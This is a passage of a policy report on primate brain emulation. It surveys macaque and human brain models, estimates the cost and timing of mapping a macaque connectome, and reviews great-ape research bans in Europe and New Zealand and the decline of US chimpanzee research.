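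Adding more anatomy has not always made such models better. *Construction of a spiking network model of macaque primary visual cortex* (Kurth, 2024), a doctoral thesis, combined a large body of data into a more detailed model of a single area, but the simulated activity was unrealistic. Kurth suspected that the estimates of local wiring were at fault, and found stark differences between older and newer reconstructions of cortical circuits. If modellers cannot yet get one well-studied area right by estimating its connections, they seem unlikely to get a whole brain right that way, and will probably need the synapse-level map.

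### Predicting a monkey's brain signals without its neurons

A Japanese group took the opposite approach and left out almost all of the anatomy. In *Digital twin brain simulator for real-time consciousness monitoring and virtual intervention*, Takahashi, Idei and colleagues (2025) used public recordings from four macaques to train and test an artificial neural network. The recordings came from electrodes on the surface of the cortex, each of which picks up the combined activity of very many cells. The team used 20 of the 128 channels, from ten brain regions. They trained the network on three animals and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this so that each animal served once as the test.

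The network has three levels, for local regions, wider brain networks and the overall state of the brain. It predicts the next moment of the signal, compares its prediction with what the electrodes recorded, and corrects its estimate of the brain's hidden state over roughly the last half-second before predicting again. Engineers call this data assimilation, and weather forecasters do much the same with new observations. When a recording switched between waking and anaesthesia, the top level was in the right state 78% of the time before the switch and 68% after it. The team could also set the top level to "anaesthetised" by hand, to mimic the effect of the drug. A separate classifier classified 89% of the resulting signals as coming from an anaesthetised monkey.

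The model failed to capture differences between individual monkeys. Given the signals it generated for the test animal, another classifier identified the right macaque only 13% of the time under anaesthesia and 7% of the time when awake, compared with 25% for random guessing among four animals. The model is therefore a "twin" of macaques in general, which may be a problem for its intended use, since Nakajo (2025), in *Development of digital twin for primate brain function*, says the group hopes for personalised treatment of mental and neurological disorders.

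The model is clearly a simulation, not an emulation, but it still makes rules harder to write, because a programme of modest size can produce electrical signals that look like those of an awake monkey.

### Darwin Monkey

Zhejiang University in Hangzhou unveiled Darwin Monkey on 2 August 2025. It is a neuromorphic computer, which means its chips contain circuits that imitate spiking neurons. According to Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer*, it has 960 chips, over 2 billion artificial neurons and more than 100 billion synapses, and uses about 2,000 watts, roughly as much as an electric kettle. Live Science called this "roughly on par" with a macaque. EHangzhou's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* (2025) went further, saying the machine can mimic the workings of a macaque's brain.

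The comparison is generous but not absurd if only neuron counts are considered. Each chip supports 2.35 million neurons, so 960 chips support about 2.26 billion. That is around a third of the 6.4 billion neurons in a rhesus macaque's brain, and perhaps two-thirds of the number in the smaller crab-eating macaque's.

Darwin Monkey is much further from a macaque brain in synapses than in neurons. It has a hundred billion synapses for 2 billion neurons, or about 50 each. Schmidt and colleagues cite measurements of 2,300 to 5,600 synapses per neuron in the visual cortex of monkeys, so Darwin Monkey has only 1 or 2% as many per neuron. The gap may be smaller across the whole brain, because most of a macaque's neurons are outside the cortex, and many of those are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few inputs. The Jülich model has about one five-hundredth as many neurons as Darwin Monkey but a quarter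 as many synapses. Intel's Hala Point, an earlier neuromorphic computer, also had more synapses than Darwin Monkey, 128 billion, with about half the neurons.

These figures are also capacities, meaning the size of the largest network that would fit on the chips. They don't show what network the chips have run. Pan Gang, who leads the project, told Science and Technology Daily that the machine can simulate the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. The announcement gives no source for any macaque wiring.

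The following month, the laboratory released *DarwinWafer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which gives a better idea of its animal models. The researchers put 64 of the same chips on a single silicon wafer and ran models of a zebrafish brain and a mouse brain. The mouse model had 9.5 million neurons, 13% of the number in a real mouse brain, with about 53 synapses each. They checked the models by comparing their patterns of connections with the biological ones, and found a correlation of 0.645 for the mouse and 0.896 for the zebrafish. They did not test whether the mouse model's neurons fired like a mouse's, and they reported no macaque model.

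The mouse model used 32 chips, although five would have been enough at the advertised number of neurons per chip. If a macaque model used the chips as sparsely, all 960 would hold about 285 million neurons, less than half as many as a marmoset has.

The name makes more sense as a measure of size. In a Chinese magazine profile of the team, Wang writes that a single chip of this generation corresponds to a gecko and the laboratory's 2020 computer to a mouse, and that Pan's field is still at the stage of "partial imitation". A major purpose of the machine is to run artificial intelligence on less power. In one of its first demonstrations, it ran a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to solve logic and mathematics problems, a task that has little to do with monkey brains.

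### A human-sized model wired from a brain scan

Simulating as many neurons as a human brain has is not enough to emulate one. At Fudan University in Shanghai, Lu, Du and colleagues ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2024). The model ran on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips also used to train AI systems, and took 65 to 119 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

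The wiring came from MRI scans of one of the researchers, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided his brain into 23,863 cubes, each 3 millimetres wide, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Diffusion tractography gave the probability that neurons in one cube connect to neurons in another, and the computer used these probabilities to draw the connections at random. An average cube contains about 3.6 million neurons, and the scans cannot distinguish individual neurons or show which way a fibre carries signals. Each simulated neuron had around 560 synapses on average, whereas a real one may have as many as 10,000.

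The team tuned the model's synapse strengths until it reproduced Feng's resting functional MRI scans with a correlation of 0.93. They tuned a smaller version, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and then generated the full 86 billion neurons from the same statistics. They point out that any larger network generated this way gives very similar scans. The other 85.8 billion neurons therefore add almost no evidence that the model is right.

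In a harder test, Lu and colleagues fed the model signals from Feng's visual cortex while he rated pictures, then compared activity in the rest of the model with activity in the rest of his brain. The average correlation fell to about 0.5, and to 0.35 in the brainstem. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the model's limits, which include having no delays between neurons and no learning.

Someone could do the same for a macaque now. At the Fudan team's ratio of neurons to GPUs, 6.4 billion neurons would need about a thousand GPUs. The model would have as many neurons as a rhesus macaque and run at the timescale of spikes, but it would still fail the minimal standard, mainly because its wiring would be statistical.

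| System | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 2,300 to 5,600 in visual cortex | Growth and experience |
| Jülich model | 4.13 million | about 5,900, plus random input | Tracing data, with gaps filled by rules |
| Darwin Monkey | about 2.2 billion (capacity) | about 50 | No macaque wiring announced |
| Fudan model | 86 billion | about 560 | MRI scans of one man |

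### The proposed route from atlases to models

Xiong, Chu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, propose a more systematic way of turning brain maps into models in *Digital twin brain* (2023). Their method starts from a brain atlas that fixes which parts connect. Algorithms then adjust everything the atlas leaves open until the model generates signals like those recorded from real brains. Finally, researchers test the model on practical problems, such as predicting how a patient would respond to brain stimulation, and improve it where it fails. *Digital twin brain* criticises The Virtual Brain, a European platform for whole-brain models, for including too little biology to count as a twin.

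They would use their own Brainnetome atlas, which divides the human brain into 246 regions. A region of that size contains tens of millions of neurons, so a model built on the atlas would be coarser than Fudan's. They also discuss models of single neurons and say atlases of other species would help, but they describe the project as "far from mindclones in science fiction". Their goals are better psychiatry and more general AI.

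The proposal gives the mapping programmes a use short of emulation. A mesoscale connectome of the macaque would be very useful to a team like Jülich's, which could replace its distance rule with measured connections, and to anyone who wanted to build a macaque model like Fudan's without relying on MRI. Models like these will probably improve steadily over the next decade. It's less clear that they will ever become emulations, because even more and better averages do not show which neuron connects to which.

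### What the wiring of one macaque would cost

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for a synapse-level map, or connectome, of a macaque brain, but one can scale up from the mouse. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated the cost of a mouse connectome in 2023. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and proofreading, in which people check the software's tracing of each neuron, would cost $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years and produce 500 petabytes of images. The whole project might take 17 years.

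Imaging costs depend mainly on how much tissue there is. A macaque's brain has a little over 200 times the volume of a mouse's, so, assuming the same resolution and the same price per cubic millimetre:

- Cost: 200 × $200–300 million = $40–60 billion
- Microscopes: 200 × 20 = 4,000, running for five years
- Images: 200 × 500 petabytes = 100,000 petabytes, or 100 exabytes

For proofreading, the simplest assumption is that each neuron takes the same amount of work. Wellcome's figures come to $100–300 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons:

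- Cost: 6.4 billion × $100–300 = $640 billion to $1.92 trillion

The total cost is between $680 billion and almost $2 trillion, nearly all of it for proofreading. With present methods it may be higher, because Schons puts the current price of proofreading a rodent neuron at about $1,000. Proofreading a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading a macaque's brain would take 128 million people one year.

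The assumption of equal work per neuron could make the estimate too low or too high. The macaque brain has about twice as much tissue per neuron as the mouse brain, and its fibres run much further. If the work grows with tissue volume, proofreading would cost $1.4–4.2 trillion. On the other hand, prefrontal neurons have fewer side branches in macaques than in mice, and the small cells of the cerebellum should be quick to check.

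Paying people to do all this proofreading is unrealistic, but it may not be necessary. In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system trained on thousands of human-checked neurons to recognize what a plausible one looks like. It rejects most of the bad joins that people used to have to find, and according to Schons it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce the proofreading bill to $8–24 billion, assuming Wellcome had not already counted on some of the same automation. Imaging would then be the larger cost.

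Imaging might get cheaper too, if expansion microscopy lets laboratories stop using electron microscopes. The non-profit E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, which give each neuron something like its own colour and make it easier for software to trace. Schons thinks these methods and PATHFINDER together could produce a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. A macaque's brain has 91 times as many neurons as a mouse's and 200 times the volume, so scaling up that cost gives $9 billion by neuron count or $20 billion by volume.

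The most hopeful figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who chart the cost of connectomes falling from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards about $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a macaque connectome would cost $6.4 billion.

| Assumptions | Imaging | Proofreading | Total for one macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellcome's mouse figures, scaled up | $40–60 billion | $640–1,920 billion | $680–1,980 billion |
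| The same, with 80 times less proofreading | $40–60 billion | $8–24 billion | $48–84 billion |
| Schons's $100 million mouse, scaled up | not separate | not separate | $9–20 billion |
| $1 per neuron | not separate | not separate | $6.4 billion |

There are reasons to doubt that the price will reach $1 per neuron by 2030. In the long report, Zanichelli and colleagues put recent work on larval zebrafish at about $100 per neuron. The price took nearly 40 years to fall by a factor of 160, and it would have to fall by another factor of 100 in about five years to meet the projection. Imaging would also have to get cheaper, since at Wellcome's prices it alone comes to $6–9 per macaque neuron. A large fall is still quite plausible, because most of the original cost was for proofreading, and automating that could break the trend. But it would not be surprising if the fall came some years late, or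 came first for fish.

A marmoset would cost far less because it has only 636 million neurons. The same calculation gives $64–191 billion for proofreading at Wellcome's prices and about $640 million at $1 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that total funding for basic neuroscience has averaged roughly half a billion dollars a year over the past 20 years. At $1 per neuron, the most hopeful price, a marmoset would take a bit more than a year of that funding and a macaque almost 13 years.

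### Recordings and computing

Recording the brain's activity is harder than mapping its wiring, which is the part of the problem that money can most clearly solve. Schons estimates that a model-builder would ideally sample every neuron 200 times a second, which for a macaque means 1.28 trillion readings a second. The best optical recordings in mice capture a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million readings a second. The macaque target is 64,000 times higher. Recording rates have risen about a thousandfold in 40 years, and at that pace closing the gap would take more than 60 years.

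Recordings in macaques are further behind. A team at Peking University led by Duan Xiaojie built a flexible probe with 1,024 channels, long enough to reach through the full depth of a macaque's brain. They used it to record over 700 single neurons at once, a world first, but this was only about one in nine million of the brain's neurons. Adding more probes helps only up to a point because each one damages the tissue it passes through. Optical recording can't replace probes because light does not reach deep enough into the brain.

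The remaining option is to infer most of the neural activity from dead tissue. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks that studies costing tens of millions of dollars could show what data it needs. The best test so far is in a larval zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 of its neurons while it was behaving, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost over $10 million since 2019, or more than $140 per neuron, and the researchers expected to finish the wiring diagram in 2026.

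Computing would cost much less than mapping the brain. Schons estimates that the simplest possible model would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. Scaling by neuron count, a macaque would need 1,500 to 1,800. At $30,000 each, these would cost around $50 million, less than 1% of the cost of even the cheapest map. The model would probably run slower than a real brain, because GPUs spend most of their time moving data and waiting for it. More realistic neurons would raise the cost, perhaps by a lot, but a shortage of computers is unlikely to delay the emulation of a monkey.

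Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation to cost about $1 billion, several times as much as the mouse connectome. If the connectome also accounts for between a tenth and a third of the total cost for a macaque, then a $6.4 billion connectome implies a total of roughly $20–64 billion. This estimate is very rough because most of it covers the least understood part of the work.

### When it might happen

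Few published forecasts cover monkeys. Hongkui Zeng of the Allen Institute told Science in 2025 that a complete mouse connectome was "achievable within 5 to 10 years", or by 2030 to 2035. The American BRAIN CONNECTS programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure to scan a whole one by 2033. Schons's 2026 roadmap predicts an emulated mouse brain in the 2030s and a human one in the late 2040s, with the human emulation costing tens of billions of dollars. He adds that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, and that both dates depend on first succeeding with a fly or a larval fish.

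Schons does not interpolate a date for a macaque emulation, but one can be estimated from dates for the mouse and the human. On a logarithmic scale of neuron counts, the macaque lies a little under two-thirds of the way from the mouse to the human. If a mouse emulation arrives in 2035 and a human one in 2048, a macaque emulation would arrive in about 2043. With Schons's allowance for delays, the estimate becomes between 2060 and 2080. The calculation assumes that difficulty rises smoothly with the number of neurons and that somebody wants to pay for a macaque emulation, and neither is certain.

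Schons doubts that AI will bring these dates forward dramatically, because chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be prepared, cut and imaged, many of the steps have to happen in sequence, and much of the skill comes from years of lab work. This seems right about the tissue work. Even if proofreading were free, the electron microscopy for a macaque would still cost an estimated $40–60 billion.

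But AI has already cut the largest item in Wellcome's budget, and the next obstacle, inferring activity from structure, is also largely a problem of finding patterns in data. If AI systems learned to make that inference well in flies, fish and mice, the builders of a macaque emulation would need fewer experiments on living monkeys and could do without most of the recordings that would otherwise be impossible for more than half a century. This is the development most likely to make Schons's dates too late, but nobody yet knows whether what the systems learned from fish would apply to primates.

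Schons's roadmap goes from insects and fish to the mouse and then directly to the human. A macaque emulation would be valuable practice, and monkeys can supply recordings that people cannot. But a project that could afford to emulate a macaque in the 2040s might be able to emulate a human only a few years later, for a few times the money, so its funders would have to decide whether emulating a macaque first was worthwhile.

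## Great ape bans in Europe and New Zealand

Great apes have brains between those of macaques and humans in size, and Schons's roadmap skips them as well. Since 1997, a series of countries have ended harmful research on great apes, so in much of the world no laboratory may do to a living chimpanzee what the mapping programmes do to macaques. These bans are the closest precedent for a rule that would halt brain emulation at a particular animal. Their value as a precedent depends on what they forbade and how much research they stopped.

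### From a British policy to a European law

Britain acted first. In November 1997 the Home Secretary, Jack Straw, announced that the government would not allow any future use of great apes as laboratory animals. When an MP later asked for the grounds, a minister repeated Straw's explanation that this was "a matter of morality", according to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament. The apes' mental and behavioural qualities, she added, made it unethical to treat them as expendable. (Her answer lists "pygmy gorillas" among the protected species, presumably meaning bonobos, also known as pygmy chimpanzees.)

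Straw could end ape research without a new law because the Home Office could refuse to license it. According to a court judgment published by The National Archives, an Act of 1986 already prohibited unlicensed experiments that might cause a vertebrate pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. But a later government could start granting licences again. For that reason, *The Ban on the Use of Chimpanzees in Biomedical Research and Testing*, an article written while ministers were deciding how to bring new European rules into British law, called for a permanent and legally binding ban.

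New Zealand passed the first law restricting research on great apes, the *Animal Welfare Act 1999*, which took effect on 1 January 2000. Section 85 requires approval from the Director-General of the responsible ministry for any research, testing or teaching that uses a gorilla, chimpanzee, bonobo or orangutan. The Director-General must consult a national ethics committee, and may approve the work only if it is in the animal's best interests, or if it is in the interests of the animal's species and the likely harm does not outweigh the benefits, so a benefit to human medicine is not enough. Offenders face up to six months in prison, a fine of up to NZ$25,000, or both.

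Brosnahan, in *New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act* (2000), describes how the law came to include a section on great apes. The government wanted to modernise a 1960 Act, partly to reassure buyers of the country's farm exports, and its bill did not mention apes. The local branch of the Great Ape Project, which campaigns for basic legal rights for great apes, then asked that they be given a right to life and freedom from cruel treatment and experiments. A parliamentary committee accepted the restriction on experiments but rejected the rest because it did not want to turn a welfare law into a rights law. The ape section therefore covers only research, testing and teaching. Brosnahan notes that it would not have helped Lola, a chimpanzee who was sold to a circus owner in 1999 and died within days of reaching Samoa.

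Four European countries followed. The Swedish Board of Agriculture issued a regulation in 2003, and the Dutch parliament passed Staatsblad's *Wet van 2 oktober 2003* (2003), which names the four protected species. Austria's parliament voted for a ban in December 2005. Belgium acted in 2008, according to *Countries banning or limiting chimpanzee research*, a list kept by the American campaign group Project R&R. In 2010 the European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) extended the ban to every member state. Governments had until November 2012 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010).

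| Country or bloc | Measure | Apes covered | Exceptions | Ape research at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Licensing policy, 1997 | Great apes | None stated | None for many years |
| New Zealand | Act of 1999, in force 2000 | Great apes | Work in the interests of the individual ape or its species | None |
| Sweden | Regulation, 2003 | Great apes; sources disagree about gibbons | Non-invasive studies of behaviour | None reported in 2005 |
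| Netherlands | Act of 2003 | Great apes | A hepatitis C vaccine project already under way | A colony of over 100 chimpanzees |
| Austria | Act of 2005, in force 2006 | Great apes and gibbons | Treatment in the ape's own interest | None |
| Belgium | Law of 2008 | Great apes | Work to preserve the species or of essential importance to it | None for some years |
| European Union | Directive of 2010 | Great apes | Preserving the species; an unexpected outbreak of serious human disease | None known since the Dutch project |

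Austria is the only country that clearly protects gibbons. The government's bill left them out, but parliament added them after what VGT, an Austrian campaign group, describes as intense debate and lobbying. VGT says that Sweden's ban excludes gibbons. However, *international comparative bioethics* (2010), a blog that quotes a Swedish campaign site, says that the ban covers nine gibbon species, and Project R&R also says that Sweden protects all apes. The Directive's ape clause leaves gibbons out, so they fall under its rules for other primates. Article 2 lets countries keep stricter rules only if they already had them on 9 November 2010, which preserved the Austrian ban.

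### How the European ban works

Article 8(3) of the Directive forbids the use of great apes in "procedures". A procedure is any scientific or educational use of an animal that may cause it at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Injecting a virus into the brain to trace fibres and implanting electrodes to record neurons are clearly procedures. A procedure need not be invasive, so isolating an ape for long enough to distress it would presumably count. The Directive applies even when an anaesthetic removes all the pain.

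The only exception to the ban is a safeguard clause, Article 55(2). A government may allow procedures on great apes if it has justifiable grounds for believing that they are essential to preserve the species, or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating condition in humans. It may do so only if no other species or method would work. The procedures must also aim to prevent, diagnose or treat human disease, to develop or test products such as drugs for that purpose, or to preserve the species.

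These aims do not include basic research, although the Directive permits it on monkeys. A laboratory that wanted to map a chimpanzee's brain to understand cognition could not use the clause, even during an epidemic. Research on Alzheimer's disease would probably not qualify either, because Alzheimer's is not an unexpected outbreak.

The European Union leaves the first decision to the national government, which adopts a provisional measure and must immediately send its reasons and evidence to the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission then has 30 days to refer the matter to a committee of member states' representatives. After the referral, the Commission either authorises the measure for a fixed period or requires the government to revoke it. The clause sets no deadline for this final decision, so a short experiment could start, and perhaps finish, before the Commission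 had ruled on it.

No government seems to have used the clause for apes. A government that tried would have trouble finding apes, because Europe has no chimpanzee colony for such research, as Open Access Government (2013) reported soon after the Directive took effect. It would have to import animals or ask a laboratory abroad to do the work.

### Kinship and social skills as the reason

The Directive's preamble justifies the special treatment of great apes by calling them the "closest species to human beings with the most advanced social and behavioural skills". An animal can feel pain without being closely related to humans or having advanced social skills, so these criteria are not a test of sentience.

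The preamble also says that people should always treat animals as "sentient creatures", and it makes no distinction here between apes and other species. The Directive covers octopuses and other cephalopods because of scientific evidence that they can experience pain and distress, and it covers mammalian foetuses in the last third of their development for a similar reason. Laboratories may still experiment on octopuses, mice and macaques if the authorities approve the project, so the ban on great ape experiments is based on apes' likeness to humans rather than on evidence that they can suffer.

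The two reasons overlap somewhat. The preamble also links the social skills of primates to the difficulty of meeting their needs in a laboratory, and an animal with a rich social life may well suffer more in a cage. But if suffering were the main reason for singling out great apes, the preamble would probably compare how much apes and macaques suffer, and it doesn't.

Other governments gave similar reasons. Straw cited the apes' cognitive and behavioural qualities, and Elisabeth Gehrer, the Austrian minister responsible for research, cited their close relationship with humans. The Great Ape Project's submission in New Zealand cited the apes' self-awareness, empathy and ability to understand what others are thinking. The ChristenUnie, a Dutch party, supported the Dutch ban but rejected kinship as the reason. It saw only a difference of degree between experiments on apes and those on other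 large mammals.

Someone who thought about emulations in this way would worry most about an emulated human, then an emulated ape, and much less about an emulated macaque. A rule based on sentience would give that ranking much less weight, because monkeys can suffer too. The ape bans are therefore better evidence that societies will protect creatures that resemble people than that they will give up research on anything that might be sentient.

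### How much research the bans ended

In most of these countries, the ban did not end any ongoing experiments. Nobody had experimented on great apes in Britain for many years when an MP proposed a ban in February 1997, according to Times Higher Education's *Monkey business* (1997). The campaigners behind the proposal wanted to prevent future experiments, particularly on BSE (mad cow disease). Austria had no ape experiments under way or awaiting approval, and Belgium had had none for some years. The evidence for Sweden is weaker because it comes from a campaign group's answer to a survey two years after the ban.

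New Zealand had 34 great apes in 1999 (28 chimpanzees and six orangutans), and nobody was doing or planning research on them. Brosnahan concluded that the ape provisions had "almost no substantial effect", and compared them with the country's laws on whaling and nuclear power, which also banned activities that were not going on there. Such bans are easy to pass because no one loses a job or a research project. Since nobody has emulated a monkey yet, most countries could ban it just as easily today, though the ban would have equally little effect at first.

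The Dutch ban is the counter-example, because it affected a research programme that was small but still active. The Biomedical Primate Research Centre in Rijswijk had the last research chimpanzees in Europe, and scientists from several countries worked with them. Eerste Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet op de dierproeven* (2003), the Dutch government's answers to the upper house of parliament, gives annual figures for the number of apes used. They total 135 for 1993 to 2001, an average of 15 a year, with a peak of 35 in 1995 and a low of two in 1998. Most of the colony had never been part of an experiment.

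In 2000 the Dutch science minister asked the national academy of sciences whether the country still needed ape research. According to Tweede Kamer's *Wijziging van de Wet op de dierproeven* (2002), the explanatory memorandum to the bill, the academy's committee found strong ethical and practical reasons for extreme restraint. It would accept experiments on chimpanzees only to counter a serious threat to public health. Even then, it thought, the small Dutch colony could contribute little, because researchers could use the large colonies in the United States. In 2001 the minister asked the centre to start no new chimpanzee research. The centre agreed, though it had no legal duty to, and cancelled contracts it had already signed. By the time the Act came into force in November 2003, the minister's request had already achieved most of what the Act was meant to do.

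The Dutch parliament exempted chimpanzee research on a hepatitis C vaccine if it had begun before 2003, which allowed one project to continue. A European team led from Leiden had tried several versions of a vaccine in rhesus macaques. It planned to give the best one to six chimpanzees and then expose them to the virus, which could infect only humans and chimpanzees. In its answers to the lower house, *Wijziging van de Wet op de dierproeven* (Tweede Kamer, 2003), the government argued that the alternative was to expose vaccinated people deliberately, which it considered unacceptable. Even lawmakers who supported the ban let an experiment finish when they thought it important and saw no substitute.

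The government also paid for the animals' retirement, under a subsidy published in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2003). In 2006, 28 chimpanzees infected with HIV or hepatitis moved to a sanctuary in Almere. Fifty-two healthy chimpanzees went to a safari park and the rest to zoos, and by October 2007 the centre had no chimpanzees left. It kept its monkeys, and *Dutch primate center awaits October animal research debate* (Schenkman, 2026) reports that parliament was due to discuss their future this autumn.

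*EU Proposal Would Spare Great Apes From Medical Research* (Bai, 2008) repeats a report that nobody in the EU had tested anything on great apes for six years. The Dutch case also casts doubt on this figure. It would put the last experiment in 2002, but the hepatitis C trial began that year and was due to finish in 2004, when the centre says it stopped all research on chimpanzees. The Dutch register may explain the discrepancy, because it counts an animal in the year its experiment ends and so would show no apes for 2002 or 2003 even though a trial was under way. The gap seems to have been about four years, which still means that the EU banned ape research after it had ended.

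### Where the Dutch research went

Some chimpanzee research moved abroad. British scientists who could not get a licence at home had been working through the Dutch centre. In Times Higher Education's *Dutch rule out chimp research* (2001), they predicted that ending the centre's chimpanzee work would either halt their projects or drive them to the United States. The Dutch government said in February 2003 that the centre's clients were already looking for alternatives, and named the United States and Japan. By August some had moved to American centres, apparently without difficulty. The minister thought prices might rise because fewer chimpanzees were available, and his government accepted that drugs tested on chimpanzees elsewhere would still reach Dutch patients.

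The government used the same reasoning to reject a ban on all primate research. It argued that laboratories still needed monkeys and that a ban would only move the experiments to countries with lower welfare standards. It did not make that argument for apes, perhaps because so little ape research remained. Chimpanzees had once been important in research on malaria and HIV, but researchers had largely switched to monkeys before the ban. The academy's committee noted that both infections progress quite differently in chimpanzees than in people.

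The main destinations for this research later closed too. In Japan, a pharmaceutical company and a group of primate researchers agreed to end invasive experiments on chimpanzees in 2006, and Kyoto University took over the company's primate park as a sanctuary. The US National Institutes of Health stopped funding biomedical research on chimpanzees in 2015. Australia had adopted a policy limiting ape research in 2003, and Spain's parliament passed a resolution supporting legal rights for great apes in 2008. But no treaty connects these measures. The Dutch government had also mentioned ape colonies in Africa, and Project R&R's list of bans includes no African country.

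In nearly every country, then, the bans only confirmed that the research had already ended. The exception was the Netherlands, which mattered more than the others because it had the animals. Even the British ban was less complete than it looked while British scientists could use the Dutch colony. Considered alone, the Dutch ban partly moved research to other countries. An emulation project might be harder to contain with a ban, because data and software are far easier to move abroad than chimpanzees.

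### What researchers may still do with apes

The bans still allow a good deal of research. Under the Directive, scientists may watch apes, set them puzzles and film the results, as long as nothing they do is likely to cause as much distress as inserting a needle. Sweden's regulation has a similar exception. New Zealand's law is stricter as written, since any research that uses an ape needs the Director-General's approval.

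Brain scans are harder to classify. A chimpanzee is unlikely to lie still in an MRI scanner without an anaesthetic, and injecting the anaesthetic purely for research probably counts as a procedure under the Directive. The Directive exempts veterinary treatment, so if a vet has to anaesthetise the animal anyway, a few more minutes in the scanner might add too little harm to count.

These laws almost never apply to dead apes. The Directive covers live animals, and New Zealand's Act defines an animal as a "live member of the animal kingdom". A laboratory can therefore slice, stain and photograph the brain of a chimpanzee that died in a zoo. Miller and colleagues counted cells in the visual cortex of a preserved chimpanzee brain. In the United States, the National Chimpanzee Brain Resource shares tissue and MRI scans with researchers. Some groups have used diffusion scans to compare chimpanzee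 connectomes with human ones. These connectomes show only bundles of fibres between regions, so they cannot replace a synapse-level map.

The bans do not cover cell cultures either, because a dish of cells is not an animal. Researchers have turned chimpanzee blood and skin cells into stem cells and grown them into brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that resemble parts of a developing brain. Taking the blood may require permission, but using a sample left over from a veterinary check would avoid that requirement.

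The European law's definition of a procedure excludes "the killing of animals solely for the use of their organs or tissues", so the ape clause, read literally, would not stop a laboratory from painlessly killing a healthy chimpanzee for its brain, although other laws might. New Zealand has covered this case since 2018, when it extended its definition of "manipulation", its term for what researchers do to animals, to include killing an animal in order to work on its body. The gap in European law hardly matters while there is no research colony to take apes from.

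### Why these laws would not reach an emulation

Suppose a chimpanzee dies of old age in a European zoo. A laboratory preserves its brain, maps every synapse, uses data on other species to infer what the map leaves out, and runs the result on a computer. The natural death involves no procedure, and the Directive does not cover dead brain tissue. The running program is neither a live vertebrate nor a cephalopod, so the ban on using great apes does not apply to it, even if it behaves exactly like the chimpanzee and feels everything the chimpanzee felt.

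The national laws would not cover an emulated ape either. The Dutch Act protects *Pan troglodytes*, a biological species, and the British one protects vertebrates. New Zealand's government can extend its Act to new kinds of animal by order, without a vote in Parliament, but only to a "member of the animal kingdom", so Parliament would have to change the definition to include software. An emulated macaque would be outside these laws for the same reasons.

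Cost and tissue quality are more serious obstacles than the law. A synapse-level map of a chimpanzee's estimated 28 billion neurons would cost $28 billion at $1 per neuron, the most optimistic price estimated for the macaque. Brains from apes that die naturally would probably also be in poorer condition than those of laboratory animals, as donated human brains are. A zoo that decides to euthanize a dying chimpanzee could limit this deterioration by having technicians ready to preserve the brain.

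The bans do restrict one part of the work, recording from living brains. In the EU, researchers may not put electrodes into a chimpanzee's brain to record its neurons, so they would have almost nothing except behaviour to check an emulated ape against. They can still record from macaques, and from some human patients who agree to it during brain surgery. The bans therefore make apes awkward to emulate, and give a project that has finished with monkeys another reason to skip apes and emulate humans next.

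Existing animal law might even encourage emulation. Article 4 of the Directive requires laboratories to use a scientifically satisfactory method without live animals wherever possible. If an emulated macaque predicted a drug's effects as well as a real macaque did, it would be such a method, and researchers might have to use it instead. New Zealand's Act promotes the replacement of research animals with "non-sentient or non-living alternatives". Parliament was presumably thinking of cell cultures and simple computer models, but because of the word "or", an emulated monkey would qualify as long as it was not alive, even if it could suffer.

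## How the United States ended research on chimpanzees

After the Netherlands gave up its research chimpanzees, European scientists could still pay an American laboratory to experiment on one. Foreign companies and academics funded 27 chimpanzee studies in the United States between 2005 and 2010, most of them on hepatitis C, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011). Its committee suspected that the EU's ban was one reason. But the EU adopted that ban only in 2010, so the lack of European laboratories that could house chimpanzees probably mattered more.

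Within four years of the committee's report, the American research had largely ended too. Congress never banned it, though members introduced bills to do so every year from 2008 to 2011. Instead, the main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), withdrew in stages, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service changed the legal status of captive chimpanzees, partly because of a dispute about antelopes.

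### A colony that was growing old

NIH bred chimpanzees in the 1980s for AIDS research. Infected chimpanzees rarely became ill, so the agency had more animals than it needed, and in 1995 it stopped breeding those it owned or supported. In 2007 an advisory council extended this breeding moratorium indefinitely, although the working group that had studied the question made no firm recommendation.

Chimpanzees can live for decades in captivity, so the moratorium worked slowly. The Institute of Medicine cites an estimate that the federally funded research population would largely disappear by 2037. NIH had in effect set an end date for its programme long before it decided that the research was unnecessary. In 2011 five American facilities held 937 chimpanzees available for research, and NIH supported 612 of them. Only 105 of the 937 were under ten years old, and 100 of those lived at the New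 Iberia Research Center in Louisiana, where most of the animals were privately owned.

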